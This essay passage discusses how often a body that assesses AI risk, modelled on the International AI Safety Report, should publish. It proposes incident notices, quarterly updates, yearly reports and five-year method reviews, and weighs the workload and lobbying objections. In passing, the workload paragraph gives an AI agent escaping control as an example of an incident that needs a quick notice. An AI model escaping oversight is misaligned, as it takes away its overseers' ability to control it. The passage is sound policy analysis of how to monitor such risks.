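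Evidence gathering is the step that benefits most from being done continuously. Staff can log new studies, incidents and test results every week, so authors don't have to search a year's literature just before the deadline. The body must still vet experts, but it can do so early. If it waits until an emergency to look for an expert on computer worms, it may have to choose between an expert with undisclosed ties and no expert at all.

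Hurrying does the most damage to the stages that make people trust the result. Scientists accept a survey partly because they had time to send in white papers and argue about them. Experts who disagree also need time to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about the meaning of a word. A secretariat can collect probability estimates in a week, but the written reasons behind them will probably be poor if the experts had only an afternoon to write them.

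Confirmation can also take a long time. Astronomers needed most of a year to show that dust could explain a signal detected at the South Pole and announced in 2014. An AI assessor who publishes within days will sometimes misinterpret a result too, so a quick notice should state what is still unconfirmed and when the next correction is due.

A yearly report can come out with almost no delay. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes making revisions "right up to the last minute." He also sends out a monthly newsletter and publicly grades his past predictions, which most official assessments don't do. But he invests in AI companies and doesn't need a committee's consent. A body that governments are supposed to trust would have to spend some of the time he saves on review and disclosure.

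### How the safety report's updates have worked

The International AI Safety Report has already tried publishing between editions. It followed its January 2025 report with a Key Update on capabilities in mid-October and another on safeguards in late November. The October update reported that several developers had strengthened their protections because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Without it, governments would have waited until February for that finding.

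The spacing was less useful. Readers had nothing new for about eight and a half months, then received two updates and a full report within four. To find the average time since the last publication, square each gap, add the squares and divide by twice the total:

(8.5² + 1.5² + 2²) / (2 × 12) ≈ 3.3 months.

With no updates, the figure would have been 6 months. Two evenly spaced updates would have cut it to 2 months. The 3.3-month figure also overstates the benefit of the actual updates, because each covered only part of the report's subject. The first, for example, did not cover safeguards.

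It is harder to tell whether the updates changed any decisions, because they contained no recommendations. The secretariat could at least ask the governments that nominate advisers which findings their officials used and how soon they used them.

### A layered schedule

No single interval suits both a break-in and a dispute about how to define loss of control. An assessment body could publish at four speeds instead. The deadlines below are only a starting point:

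| Publication | Timing | Contents | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Within 7 days of confirming the basic facts | What happened, what remains unknown, who may be at risk | A duty editor and two outside experts |
| Short update | Every 3 months | Findings that have changed, with the old and new wording | A small group of named authors |
| Yearly report | Every 12 months | All findings, the authors' estimates and dissents, and any advice | All the authors |
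| Review of method | Every 5 years | Scope, definitions, membership rules and the record of past forecasts | People who did not write the reports |

The process in the last row runs on nearly the same timescale as a midterm assessment. Its slowness is useful because readers can compare findings from year to year only if the definitions stay the same.

The most obvious objection is the workload. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a yearly report takes 30 writers ten weeks each, or 300 person-weeks. If each quarterly update takes eight writers two weeks, four updates add 64 person-weeks, about a fifth more. Some of that work would go into the yearly report anyway. Incidents, such as an agent escaping, are harder to plan for because professors who work on the report part-time can't cancel classes whenever one happens. The body would need permanent staff to write incident notices, and a government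 that wanted quick warnings would have to pay those staff even when they had little to do.

The layers could also contradict one another, a problem the Academies feared when they suspended their standing committees. A lobbyist would then quote whichever document helped most. Numbering the findings would reduce the confusion. If an update changed finding 12, the online yearly report would show the new wording next to the old, with the date and the reason. Frequent updates can still make random variation look like a trend, for example when a model does slightly better on one quarter's tests, so authors should be free to publish an update that reports no important change.

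The strongest argument for a slow schedule is that it reduces lobbying. Even a midterm assessment can't reopen a decadal survey's ranking. If the ranking could change every three months, supporters of every rejected project would campaign all year. AI developers have more money to spend on lobbying than planetary scientists do, and a quarterly risk assessment would give them four chances a year to soften a finding.

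The body can limit this by updating its evidence more often than its advice. A quarterly update could report that models had become better at breaking into networks, but the recommended safeguards would change only once a year unless a decision rule written in advance required an earlier change. Companies and regulators would also find it easier to follow advice that stayed the same for a year.

Fixed dates also let a developer publish good results the week before an update closes and hold back a bad one until the week after. The quarterly updates could discourage this by listing both the date a developer learned of a problem and the date it told the authors. Incident notices have no cut-off, so a confirmed break-in would still become public within days.
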